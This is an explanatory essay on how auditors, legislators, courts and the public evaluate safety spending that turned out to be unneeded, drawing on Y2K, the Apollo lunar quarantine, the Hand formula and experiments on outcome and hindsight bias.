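# How oversight bodies and the public judge safety spending that proved unnecessary

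## When safety spending counts as unnecessary

A precaution is anything costly that people do to make a harm less likely or less severe. Governments stockpile medicines and order evacuations, electricity companies build spare capacity, and software firms delay products for more testing. People pay the cost before they know whether the harm will occur. Rare harms usually don't occur, so most precautions against them are followed by no disaster, and someone then has to decide whether the money was well spent.

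The "Y2K bug" is the best-known case. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so 2000 could look like 1900, and in the late 1990s governments and companies paid to check and rewrite them. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put the American cost at about $100 billion. *The Y2K scare* (2005), by the Australian economist John Quiggin, put the worldwide cost at as much as US$500 billion. On 1 January 2000 very little broke. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in a blog post, *Y2K*, that hardly anyone had changed their mind: the people who did the repairs still think them a great success, the sceptics still point to the lack of any serious evaluation, and the public is confused.

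### Three meanings of "unnecessary"

Part of the confusion lies in the word. People call a precaution unnecessary in three quite different situations.

Safety spending can prove unnecessary because a real danger never came. If a family insures its house against fire for thirty years and the house never burns, the premiums still bought protection while a fire was possible, and few people would call the policy a mistake.

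Safety spending can also look unnecessary because it worked. When a river rises and the levee holds, the streets stay dry, and a resident who never saw the river may be unable to tell that year from one without a flood. Writers on disasters call this the preparedness paradox, in which a precaution that works removes the visible evidence that anyone needed it.

Safety spending also counts as unnecessary when the danger never existed or when the precaution could not have worked. In both cases the money bought no protection, but whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question.

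Y2K spending has had defenders and critics under all of these descriptions. In *Y2K aftermath*, written for finance directors two months after the date change, Guenier (2000) compared the spending to fire insurance. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because Guenier also held that many business systems had failed and that the repair work had kept those failures small and isolated, which is more like sprinklers putting out a fire than an unused insurance policy. Quiggin accepted that the repairs prevented some minor problems but thought most of the money was wasted, because countries such as Italy, whose coordinating body first met in February 1999, came through about as well as those that had spent heavily. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, published in The Conversation, gives the usual reply that software patches went out worldwide, so the countries that prepared also protected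 the ones that did not.

NASA's quarantine of the Apollo astronauts is a clearer case of safety spending that bought no protection. The agency isolated returning crews for 21 days after Apollo 11, 12 and 14, in case they had brought back organisms from the Moon. According to Scientific American, scientists considered lunar life a remote possibility, but NASA acted because the consequences could have been catastrophic. It ended the practice with Apollo 15. There turned out to be no danger, and the containment was also faulty. DT Next's *Cosmic luck*, a news report on research by the historian Dagomar Degroot, describes a laboratory that cost tens of millions of dollars and whose gloveboxes and sterilisers cracked, leaked or flooded during inspections and tests. In the weeks after Apollo 11 returned, 24 workers came into contact with lunar material that the building was supposed to contain.

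The quarantine was not foolish just because the Moon turned out to be lifeless, since nobody could be sure of that in advance. The leaking equipment is a fairer reason to criticize it, because officials knew about the leaks at the time.

### The cost test

Economists and lawyers have a standard way to rate a precaution from the position of the person who had to decide. Let L be the size of the possible loss, p its probability without the precaution, q its probability with the precaution, and C the precaution's cost. Someone who does nothing faces an expected loss (the average over many such situations) of p × L. Someone who buys the precaution pays C for certain and still faces q × L. Buying is the better choice when C + q × L is less than p × L, which comes to

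C < (p − q) × L.

An illustration with invented numbers: a precaution costs 10 million and lowers the chance of a 1 billion loss from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is 4% of 1 billion, or 40 million, four times the price. Assuming that the precaution never causes a loss of its own, 100 such decisions would on average turn out like this:

| Cases in 100 | Without the precaution | With the precaution | What an onlooker sees |
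|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | No loss | No loss, 10 million spent | Nothing happened |
| 4 | Loss of 1 billion | No loss, 10 million spent | Nothing happened |
| 1 | Loss of 1 billion | Loss of 1 billion, 10 million spent | A disaster despite the spending |

Across all 100 cases, the decision makers spend 1 billion and avoid losses of 4 billion, but the money makes a difference in only 4 cases. An onlooker sees 99 calm outcomes, 95 of which would have been calm without the precaution. An official who followed the test perfectly would therefore look wasteful nearly every time.

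The formula also separates the two faults in the Apollo quarantine. If everyone knows that a danger does not exist, p is zero and no precaution is worth paying for. Before Apollo 11, p was small but not zero, and a small p multiplied by an enormous L can justify heavy spending. If a precaution cannot work, however, q equals p, so the difference is zero and no L is large enough to justify the spending. According to the news report, the quarantine could at most have slowed the microbes' release while scientists looked for a countermeasure. That might have been worth something, but much less than the containment NASA promised in public.

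A well-known American case contains an earlier version of this test. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) reasoned that an owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution when its burden B is less than the probability P of the accident multiplied by the injury L, or B < PL. The barge's owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Hand's formula includes the whole expected loss, as if the precaution would remove the risk completely. A law review article, *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, more exactly compares the cost of the measure with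 the expected harm it would have avoided, which is (p − q) × L, where p and q are the probabilities of the accident without and with the measure.

A programme can pass the test as a whole and still contain waste. Suppose the first 5 million in the illustration lowers the risk from 5% to 1.2%, and the second 5 million lowers it from 1.2% to 1%. The second half then costs 5 million but reduces expected losses by 2 million. Quiggin made this kind of complaint about Y2K spending. He thought a vigorous effort was reasonable for the few systems that could not be allowed to stop. For the rest, he recommended "fix on failure", which means waiting for a fault and then repairing it.

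The other is that p and q are estimates, and estimates for rare dangers can change a lot. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment) to fail at the date change. After testing in the last quarter of 1999, the forecast was 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Much smaller revisions can reverse the verdict on a precaution. If the starting risk in the illustration were 1% instead of 5%, and the precaution still removed four fifths of it, the expected saving would be 8 million, less than the precaution's cost of 10 million.

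### Prevention as insurance

The Harvard health economist Joseph Newhouse (2020) argues in *An Ounce of Prevention* that prevention should be judged by everything it can be expected to achieve. He treats it as a kind of insurance, because the cost is certain and immediate, while the benefit comes later, if at all. He thinks critics are wrong to focus on how much money a precaution saved, since cancer treatments are not rejected for failing to pay for themselves.

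Newhouse reports that only about 20% of preventive health measures both improve health and reduce costs. Another 60% or so improve health for less than $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year (one year of life in perfect health), a price that a common American rule of thumb treats as acceptable. A rule that prevention must save money would therefore reject about four in five measures, most of them good value. But prevention isn't always worth buying, since roughly a tenth of the measures either make expected health worse or cost more than $1 million per quality-adjusted life year.

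Newhouse's argument applies to other fields if L in the cost test includes everything of value that the harm would destroy, lives and health as well as budgets. It also explains why a precaution may be worth buying even if it costs somewhat more than the expected saving, because risk-averse people gain from measures that wouldn't be worth the price to someone indifferent to risk. A town that a 1 billion loss would bankrupt might sensibly pay 45 million for the precaution in the illustration, even though the expected saving is only 40 million.

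The analogy has limits. Newhouse points out that a policyholder can lose only the premium, whereas prevention can do harm. In one large study of breast cancer screening, 116 of every 1,000 mammograms gave an abnormal result, and about 111 of those women did not have cancer. They still faced further tests, perhaps a biopsy. C must therefore include a precaution's side effects as well as its price. A second difference matters more for public opinion. An insured family receives a cheque after a fire, but nobody receives anything after a successful precaution, and the official who paid for it has no comparable proof that it was worth having.

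### Judging the decision and judging the result

The cost test is a form of ex ante judgement, which means rating a decision by what the decision maker knew, or could have known, at the time. Ex post judgement means rating it by what happened afterwards. Decision analysts regard this distinction as elementary. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who called a decision "a bet" whose quality depends on the stakes and the odds.

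Results are sometimes still legitimate evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge often doesn't know what the decision maker knew, and in that case a bad result is a reasonable clue that the decision was flawed. Results also help with the next decision of the same sort. Ten false alarms from one flood-warning system are a good reason to trust the eleventh warning less, but they don't show that the first evacuation was a mistake.

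Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse because of its result, even when the person judging it has all the information the decision maker had. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was once it is known. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, explain the difference with a risky operation in which the patient dies. An observer with hindsight bias exaggerates how foreseeable the death was, while one with outcome bias condemns the decision to operate, or the surgeon's competence, because the patient died.

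Suppose a hurricane turns out to sea after an evacuation. One critic shows hindsight bias by saying that anybody could have seen it would turn. Another shows outcome bias by calling the evacuation a blunder even though he accepts that the chance of a direct hit was 5% and that this was worth acting on. A written record of the forecast would rebut the first critic but wouldn't change the second critic's mind. Baron and Hershey thought that hindsight bias could affect how people rate a decision. Blank and colleagues surveyed people in Britain and Germany after the 2012 Olympics and found that the two biases worked separately, although their data were correlations from a single case.

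People can agree to judge safety spending by what was known at the time and still disagree about whether it was necessary. The Senate committee defended the Y2K spending because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced its members that the threat was real and that inaction was too dangerous. Quiggin also relied on evidence available before 2000, but he used it to attack the spending. Consultants had forecast that 35% of Y2K failures would come during 1999, as organisations began their 2000 financial years, but nobody reported a failure in a critical system that year. Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This inference is weaker than it looks, because earlier repairs could explain some of the lack of failures, and a small risk could have remained. But hindsight bias cannot explain his conclusion, because he was already arguing in the Australian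 press in September 1999 that the bug might never cause serious problems. Much of the disagreement is over which evidence should have counted and how early in the years-long programme somebody should have reassessed the risk.

### Who judges, and with what powers

Voters can remove officials without explaining why. Auditors publish findings. The Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Year 2000 Problem* describes the office as auditing public bodies and reporting independently to parliament, the government and the community. Published findings can embarrass a department but seldom recover any money. Legislators hold inquiries, in which they can call witnesses and recommend new laws. A regulator that sets electricity or water prices can disallow a cost, so that the company's shareholders pay it instead of its customers. Courts award damages to people harmed by the lack of a precaution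 or, as with the *Anna C*, reduce what a careless owner can recover.

Some of these judges have a stake in the answer. The Senate committee that found the Y2K effort justified had spent two years raising awareness of the problem and encouraging organisations to prepare. A US House subcommittee concluded that the more than $8 billion of federal Y2K spending had not been wasted. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reported that the subcommittee's members took heavy spending by private companies as a sign that the money had been needed, and did not investigate whether agencies had wasted any of it. Quiggin describes Australia's official account of its national effort, which cost an estimated A$12 billion, as a self-congratulatory 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits.

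These powers also make it easier to punish too little safety spending than too much. Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well, and a negligence claim needs an injured party. A regulator can punish overspending by disallowing a cost, but most organisations that spent money on Y2K had no such regulator. In Quiggin's view, an American company that skipped the repairs and then suffered a breakdown was almost certain to lose in court, while nobody sued over other companies' overspending.

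## What a quiet outcome shows about the risk and the precaution

When a precaution is followed by nothing, an onlooker learns something about the danger, but usually very little. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the amount. For two rival explanations it comes to

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

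Suppose Maria puts a town's risk of a serious flood at 10% a year and Tom puts it at 1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. A year then passes without a flood. Tom gave that outcome a 99% chance and Maria gave it 90%, so the listener should now favour Tom by 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.90). If the years are independent, each further quiet year multiplies the odds by 1.1 again, and they reach 20 to 1 after about 31 quiet years. A single flood cancels about 24 quiet years, because Maria thought a flood ten times as likely as Tom did.

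If the town builds a levee that cuts the risk by nine tenths, whichever forecaster is right, Maria's estimate of the chance of a flood falls to 1% a year and Tom's falls to 0.1%. A quiet year then favours Tom's forecast by only 0.999 to 0.990, and it takes about 331 quiet years to favour it by 20 to 1. A more effective levee would make each quiet year even weaker evidence about the underlying risk.

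Quiet outcomes provide almost as little evidence about whether a precaution works. In the earlier cost-test example, a precaution lowered the chance of a loss from 5% to 1%. Of every 100 cases, 99 ended quietly, but the precaution prevented a loss in only 4 of those, and nobody could tell which 4. An observer who began with even odds that the precaution worked or was useless, leaving the risk at 5%, would need about 73 quiet outcomes in a row to become 20 to 1 confident that it worked.

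A quiet outcome is even less informative when people disagree about both the risk and the precaution. An engineer may believe that the risk was 5% and that the repairs cut it to 1%, while a sceptic believes that it was 1% all along and that the repairs did nothing. Both give a quiet outcome a 99% probability, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and a thousand quiet years would not change the odds between their views. They need other evidence, either from places that did not take the precaution or from tests of whatever was supposed to fail.

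### Why success looks like a false alarm

In the preparedness paradox, people mistake a danger that was averted for one that never existed. Someone who paid for a useless precaution can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit it for the quiet outcome, since nothing bad happens in either case.

In *The Prophet's Paradox*, a 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a warning, the more they do about it, and the less credit the person who gave it receives when the disaster doesn't happen. His example came from a critic of his work on pandemics, who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as an exaggerated scare. The predicted harm didn't happen partly because of the Montreal Protocol, the international agreement to reduce the chemicals that destroy ozone, but nobody can name the people who would otherwise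 have developed cancer.

However, someone who gave a false warning can also claim that it prevented the disaster. Supporters of the Montreal Protocol have better evidence than the absence of cancers, because scientists can directly measure ozone and the chemicals that destroy it, but most precautions leave much less evidence of their effect.

The economists Benoît and Dubra (2006) argue in *The problem of prevention* that too little prevention often follows from rational calculation. When people understand a risk poorly, good experience can lead them to underestimate it and then to spend too little on preventing it. In the flood example, suppose Maria is right and the risk is 10%. A listener who began with even odds would estimate it at 5.5%. About 35 in 100 towns facing that risk would still get through ten years without a flood, and in those towns the listener's estimate would fall to about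 3.5%. The listener would have reasoned correctly, but the town might then cancel a precaution it needs.

In the published version, *On the problem of prevention*, Benoit and Dubra (2013) add that backups and better technology lead people to take less care. The chance of an accident can then stay the same even though the equipment appears safer. Someone who judged the risk by counting new safety devices or quiet years would underestimate it.

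The record also leaves out the very worst disasters, because nobody survives to record them. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short blog post, imagines one civilisation that pays to deflect asteroids and another that ignores them. As long as the second civilisation exists, no asteroid has destroyed it, so its neglect looks safe. A survey of companies that skipped a precaution has a milder version of this problem, since it will miss any that went out of business as a result.

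### The year 2000 problem in detail

Y2K is a useful test of these ideas because it offered both kinds of evidence that a quiet outcome lacks. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch what happened, and some countries and firms prepared much less than others.

Two-digit years caused errors whenever a program sorted, compared or subtracted dates on either side of 2000. In January 2000 the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera calculated that children born in 1995 were 95 years old and denied their parents a family subsidy. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes several related faults. Some personal computers would restart with the date 1 April 1980. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file. Others knew that century years are not normally leap years but had forgotten the exception for years divisible by 400.

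Programmers had two main ways to repair old software. They could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but expensive, because all the systems that exchanged data had to change together. Or they could use "windowing", in which the program reads 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019 and the rest as years in the 1900s. Windowing was cheaper, but it only postponed the fault until the end of the window. Many organisations bought new systems instead.

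Nobody knows the total cost of preparing for Y2K. Worldwide estimates run from $200 billion to the $500 billion that Quiggin cited, and Thomas, who led this work internationally for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, says the evidence for them is poor. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort from the White House, explained in an interview, the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), that the lower figure came from officials' estimate that the $100 billion of American spending was close to half of the world's. In Britain, Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, estimated that the whole country spent £20 billion. Central government accounted for £380 million of that, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2001), the record of Parliament. These are all gross figures, and the true cost of the precaution was lower because, as Koskinen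 pointed out, many companies replaced equipment that they would have scrapped within two or three years anyway.

Tests before 2000 showed that the Y2K fault existed. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, they shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that about 1,700 of its vulnerable systems were critical and that 35% needed fixing, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000).

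But tests also showed how rare the fault could be. Thomas reports that the food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Only 4% of those, about three devices, had a problem with the year 2000. Kraft had good reason to look, since a bad controller could undercook food, but more than 99% of the checks found nothing to repair.

### What failed, and what the official reviews concluded

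The most serious American failure was probably at the Pentagon, which could no longer process data from one of its intelligence satellite systems shortly after midnight Greenwich time. The GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors, records that the ground station returned to full operation on 3 January. Thomas attributes the failure to a botched Y2K repair. If so, the precaution caused the loss. Wind-shear alarms, which warn pilots of sudden changes in wind, stopped at eight American sites for about two hours, but the weather was mild enough that this did not matter. By mid-February, contractors for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

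The first week of January 2000 was too early to judge the outcome quiet, because some of the harm took longer to appear. A computer system used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's ages that month, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. According to Thomas, the error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

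Even the list of failures is uncertain. Thomas includes 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries. The Senate committee's section on American utilities lists minor faults at seven nuclear plants, none of them in safety systems. The committee could not verify each incident on its list or confirm that the date change had caused it.

The official reviews were nearly all favourable, but they mostly answered a different question from the sceptics'. The GAO looked for management lessons and did not try to work out whether a cheaper programme would have done as well. It concluded that critical services could have been disrupted if any major part of government or business had neglected the problem. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up with help from the United Nations and the World Bank, conceded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known", but its director said that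 the problem would have significantly disrupted daily life in many parts of the world if ignored.

The British government came closer to a calculation. It reported that the tax authority had spent £30 million on repairs and that dealing with a failure of the collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper figure, the spending was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a failure by more than 10 percentage points. A reduction that large is quite possible for large, old systems full of dates, but the government didn't estimate the probability.

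### Countries and firms that spent little

The sceptics' best evidence comes from those who did not prepare. Quiggin notes that months before the date change, the head of Italy's Y2K body estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year, and the American and Australian governments began withdrawing non-essential embassy staff from some countries. The expected breakdowns did not happen, and small businesses and schools that had done nothing to prepare reopened in January with few problems.

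This is much stronger evidence than one quiet year in one town, because so many unprotected systems faced the same test on the same night. If 500 unrepaired firms each had an independent 1% chance of a crippling failure, the chance that all 500 would escape would be less than 1%. But the argument holds only if the firms really had gone without repairs and any failures would have become known.

The engineers dispute both conditions. Goodwin reports an analysis by the research firm GartnerGroup, which found that a widely repeated figure of £1.6 million for Italy's spending covered only the running costs of its coordination office. Italian departments and businesses had spent billions. Thomas cites figures for 1999 that put spending per telephone line at about $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Telephone lines are a rough stand-in for the number of computer systems.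 On this measure, Italy spent about half as much as the United States, so it is a poor example of a country that did nothing. But the same kind of index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and Bulgaria had no serious breakdown either.

Late starters also got more for their money. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of business software in 1996, and that the price later fell to a few pennies as automatic tools improved. They could use the results of some expensive early work for free. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which engineers tested for about a year without finding a problem, so a country that began in 1999 could leave its lifts alone. Many poorer countries also ran their power and telephone networks on analogue equipment, which did not use dates.

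Others had faults but did not report them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, blamed embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Some organisations had turned their clocks back or switched to manual operation until they could make repairs.

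Quiggin answers much of this. He argues that having fewer computers might explain why poorer countries escaped, but not why Italy did, and that countries with older machines should have suffered more. The public had heard that the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, which a foreign software patch could not have fixed. If borrowing other people's repairs worked so well, Australia should have done the same. He regards the faults that firms repaired quietly as proof that "fix on failure" was workable.

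His last two points are good, but they concern what a single country or firm should have spent while others were already paying for the research. Australia could perhaps have waited for American tools, but the United States had to build them, and if every country had copied Italy there would have been far fewer tools to borrow. The comparison therefore supports the view that many organisations overspent at the margin, but it cannot show what would have happened if nobody had made repairs. Spending also didn't vary at random, because the countries most dependent on computers tended to start early and spend the most.

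Comparisons between users of the same software avoid some of these difficulties. American shops that had not installed a free upgrade to one payment program charged customers twice, according to the Senate committee's list. Most of the misdated Medicare claims came from providers that had not updated their systems, according to a Medicare agency official cited by the GAO. In these cases the repair would have prevented a real fault, but the damage was mostly a nuisance that people could fix afterwards. This fits Quiggin's view of ordinary office systems rather well.

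Fixing on failure fits the hospital case badly, because it works only if someone notices the failure in time, and a wrong test result looks just like a right one. A former laboratory software engineer, commenting on Quiggin's later blog post, made the related objection that blood samples perish, so a laboratory that stops for repairs loses tests as well as time. Quiggin had always made an exception for critical systems. He objected to advice that treated every organisation as if it ran one, and recalled sitting on the board of a body that mainly produced reports and was told to check even its microwave ovens.

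### When a result is fair evidence about a decision

An outcome can be evidence about the person who made the decision as well as about the danger. This requires that careful and careless people tend to get different results, and that whoever is judging them cannot directly observe how careful they were. Economic models in which voters infer a politician's ability from results use the same idea.

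Suppose a careful computer manager leaves a 1% chance of a serious failure and a careless one leaves 20%. A company director who cannot read code starts from even odds on which kind the company has hired. If the system fails, the odds become 20 to 1 that the manager was careless. If it doesn't, the director should be only about 55% confident that the manager was careful. The director can therefore reasonably blame the manager after a failure without outcome bias. But a director who has the complete test records and can understand them learns nothing more about the manager's decisions from the failure.

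The quiet start to 2000 was also fair evidence that some insiders had known something outsiders did not. In 1999 many outside forecasters dismissed the reassurances of national Y2K coordinators as self-serving. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found afterwards that the coordinators' predictions had almost always been more accurate. The Center worked closely with the coordinators and had reason to praise them, but its finding is plausible, because they knew which systems their countries used and would have to answer for a false assurance. The Finnish gas company, which depended entirely on Russian gas, had correctly dismissed fears about the supply. Australia's Treasury earned a little credit too, because it had been puzzled by a decision to rate Germany and Japan as high risk, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

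These people had predicted calm, but the same quiet January is much weaker evidence about an official who spent heavily to prevent a disaster. The official may have seen test results that put the risk at 5% and then spent money to cut it to 1%, or may have panicked over a danger that did not exist. A quiet outcome would follow 99% of the time in the first case and 100% of the time in the second, so it only very slightly raises the odds that the official panicked. An auditor would have to ask for the test results to tell the two cases apart.

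## How individuals rate a decision once they know the result

An auditor who reads every test result also knows what happened afterwards, and that knowledge may affect the verdict. Psychologists have studied this by giving people all the information the decision maker had, telling them the outcome, and asking them to rate only the decision.

### One decision with two results

Baron and Hershey ran five such studies with students. In one scenario, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

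The scenario puts the risk at 8%, so the man's death is not evidence that the physician overlooked a danger. In the gambling scenarios, likewise, a fair roulette wheel settled every bet, and the students knew everything the gambler knew. Unless the students disbelieved what they read, any difference between their ratings of the two versions had to come from the result.

Twenty students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Participants in the other four studies also judged decision makers more favorably after good results.

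| Study | Participants | What they rated | Effect of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.7 points higher after success |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher after a win |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the physician's competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 and 3.4 points higher |
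| 5 | 111 | Willingness to let a classmate choose a gamble for them | After wins, 18 more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 more and 20 less |

The gaps in the medical studies are fairly small, at most 5 points on a 60-point scale. In the first study, students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs. But each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would hide part of the effect.

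The fifth study avoided this problem by showing each student only one set of results. Students imagined that a classmate would twice choose a deck and draw a card on behalf of them both, and that each of them would win $20 whenever the card was red. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix nobody knew. In one version, the classmate drew red from the mystery deck, switched to the ordinary deck and won again. The switch was a mistake, because the first red card made it more likely that the mystery deck was mostly red. In another version, the classmate drew black from the mystery deck, sensibly switched and lost again. Of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, who had reasoned better, 3 became more willing and 12 became less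 willing.

Many participants accepted that results should not count. In the fourth study, Baron and Hershey left out the ratings of people who thought results should count, and the remaining ratings were still higher for decisions that turned out well. After the first study, four students said they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Baron and Hershey suggest several reasons why people judge a decision by its result. A death draws attention to the arguments against operating, which were just as good before the operation. Bad results often do follow from bad decisions, and people may apply this rule too broadly. Some people also treat luck as a personal quality. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". The researchers could test only the explanation about attention. They found some support for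 it, but not in every kind of case, so it cannot account for the whole effect.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart scenario with 692 online participants. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting the data, and showed each person only one version. When the physician made the decision, it scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made it, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings vary), which psychologists consider large. The same scenario had produced gaps of 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study, although the different designs make the figures hard to compare.

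Only 44 participants said that the result should not count, and they still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96). The gap is 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Participants as a whole averaged about 4.3 when asked whether they should take the result into account, on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Baron and Hershey's students mostly regarded the influence of results as an error, but many members of the public seem to think that a decision maker should answer for results.

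However, the average rating stayed above zero even when the patient died, so participants still thought the operation was more right than wrong. No group rated the decision without learning the result, so the experiment cannot show whether the success raised the ratings, the death lowered them, or both.

The effect may not extend to every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports a failed preregistered attempt to repeat an experiment in which chance results had changed people's judgements of how ethical a decision was.

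### Blame for leaving out a precaution

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students to judge whether a city should pay someone to watch a new drawbridge in winter. No boats passed in those months, but ice or a drifting barge could jam under the bridge and flood the banks unless an operator raised it in time. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage. By Learned Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

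One group of students heard the evidence presented at a planning meeting, before anyone knew what would happen. The rest heard nearly the same evidence, from the same actors, presented at a trial. In the trial version, the city had not hired an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge in its first winter, and the resulting flood had damaged a bakery. The evidence was ambiguous. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years (about 8%), but had never risen as high as the new bridge. A retired inspector remembered boats breaking loose four or five times in 40 years, but could not say when.

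Of the 25 students at the planning meeting, 6 (24%) would have hired the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) found the city liable for not hiring one. The judge had told about half of the trial group to think of other ways events could have turned out, and had reminded them that hindsight is 20/20. This advice made almost no difference, as 56% of those who received it found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not.

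Students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the flood risk, which suggests hindsight bias. But those who found the city liable put the risk at about 18% on average, only slightly more than the 16% given by those who would have hired the operator. Some students may have chosen a verdict first and then picked a number above or below 10% to match. Unlike a planning meeting, a trial also invites people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge this difference, and they also acknowledge that real jurors discuss the case and receive instructions about the burden of proof.

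The experiment measured blame for too little precaution. It had no version in which the city hired the operator, no flood came, and taxpayers had to decide whether the $100,000 was wasted. Hindsight bias could work against the city in that case too, because people who know that no flood came may conclude that a flood was never likely. The experiment found that 57% blamed the city for not spending the money, but it didn't measure how many would have blamed it for hiring an operator who turned out to be unnecessary.

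### Precautions followed by nothing

Most cases in these experiments involve a risky choice that went well or badly, such as an operation, a gamble or an unattended bridge. Two sets of scenarios in Baron and Hershey's data come close to a different case, a costly precaution against a harm that never occurs.

In their third study, a man can accept $200 or take an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average, so accepting the $200 is like paying $40 for safety. He learns how the gamble would have turned out even if he declines it. Students rated the safe choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Across four such pairs, caution that proved unnecessary lowered the decision maker's rating by 5.0 points, about half the 9.9-point drop for taking the riskier option and failing.

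The individual scores are more encouraging for cautious officials than that average. The man who took the $200 and missed out on $300 scored 9.3, while the man who gambled and won scored 7.5. Students marked people down for needless caution but still rated it above a lucky risk, both here and in two other sets of gambles that offered a guaranteed sum. The exception was a choice between two long shots, where neither option was really safe.

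The other example is a medical test for a woman with a 5% chance of having a cancer. She and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women like her, 40 would have cancer and test positive, and 190 would test positive without having it. Even a positive result would mean only a 17% chance of cancer, which is too low to justify treatment. The test also has costs and dangers, so by the woman's own standard it is not worth doing.

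The students rated the physician's decision to test 16.8 out of 30 when the test was negative and the woman turned out to be healthy. When the physician skipped the test and she turned out to be equally healthy, they rated the decision −1.0. The fourth study found a wider gap, 18.7 against −10.5. So these students preferred a useless precaution to none, even when nothing bad happened. They may not have done the arithmetic, and people may be more tolerant of extra medical tests than of extra government spending. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always look back on an unneeded precaution as a waste.

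*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) suggests a similar pattern. It surveyed about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States, where tornado warnings are frequent. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. People reported much more relief after a false alarm than during a warning (1.6 points higher on a five-point scale) and more gratitude (1.4 points higher), but no change in anger.

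It is easy to feel relieved when a precaution takes only a few minutes in a basement, but the total cost is large. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under warnings between 1996 and 2004. That is about $10 a person, and nobody gets a bill for it. The cost would be much easier to see if a department spent $2.7 billion on an emergency stockpile that it never used.

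### Whether false alarms weaken the next warning

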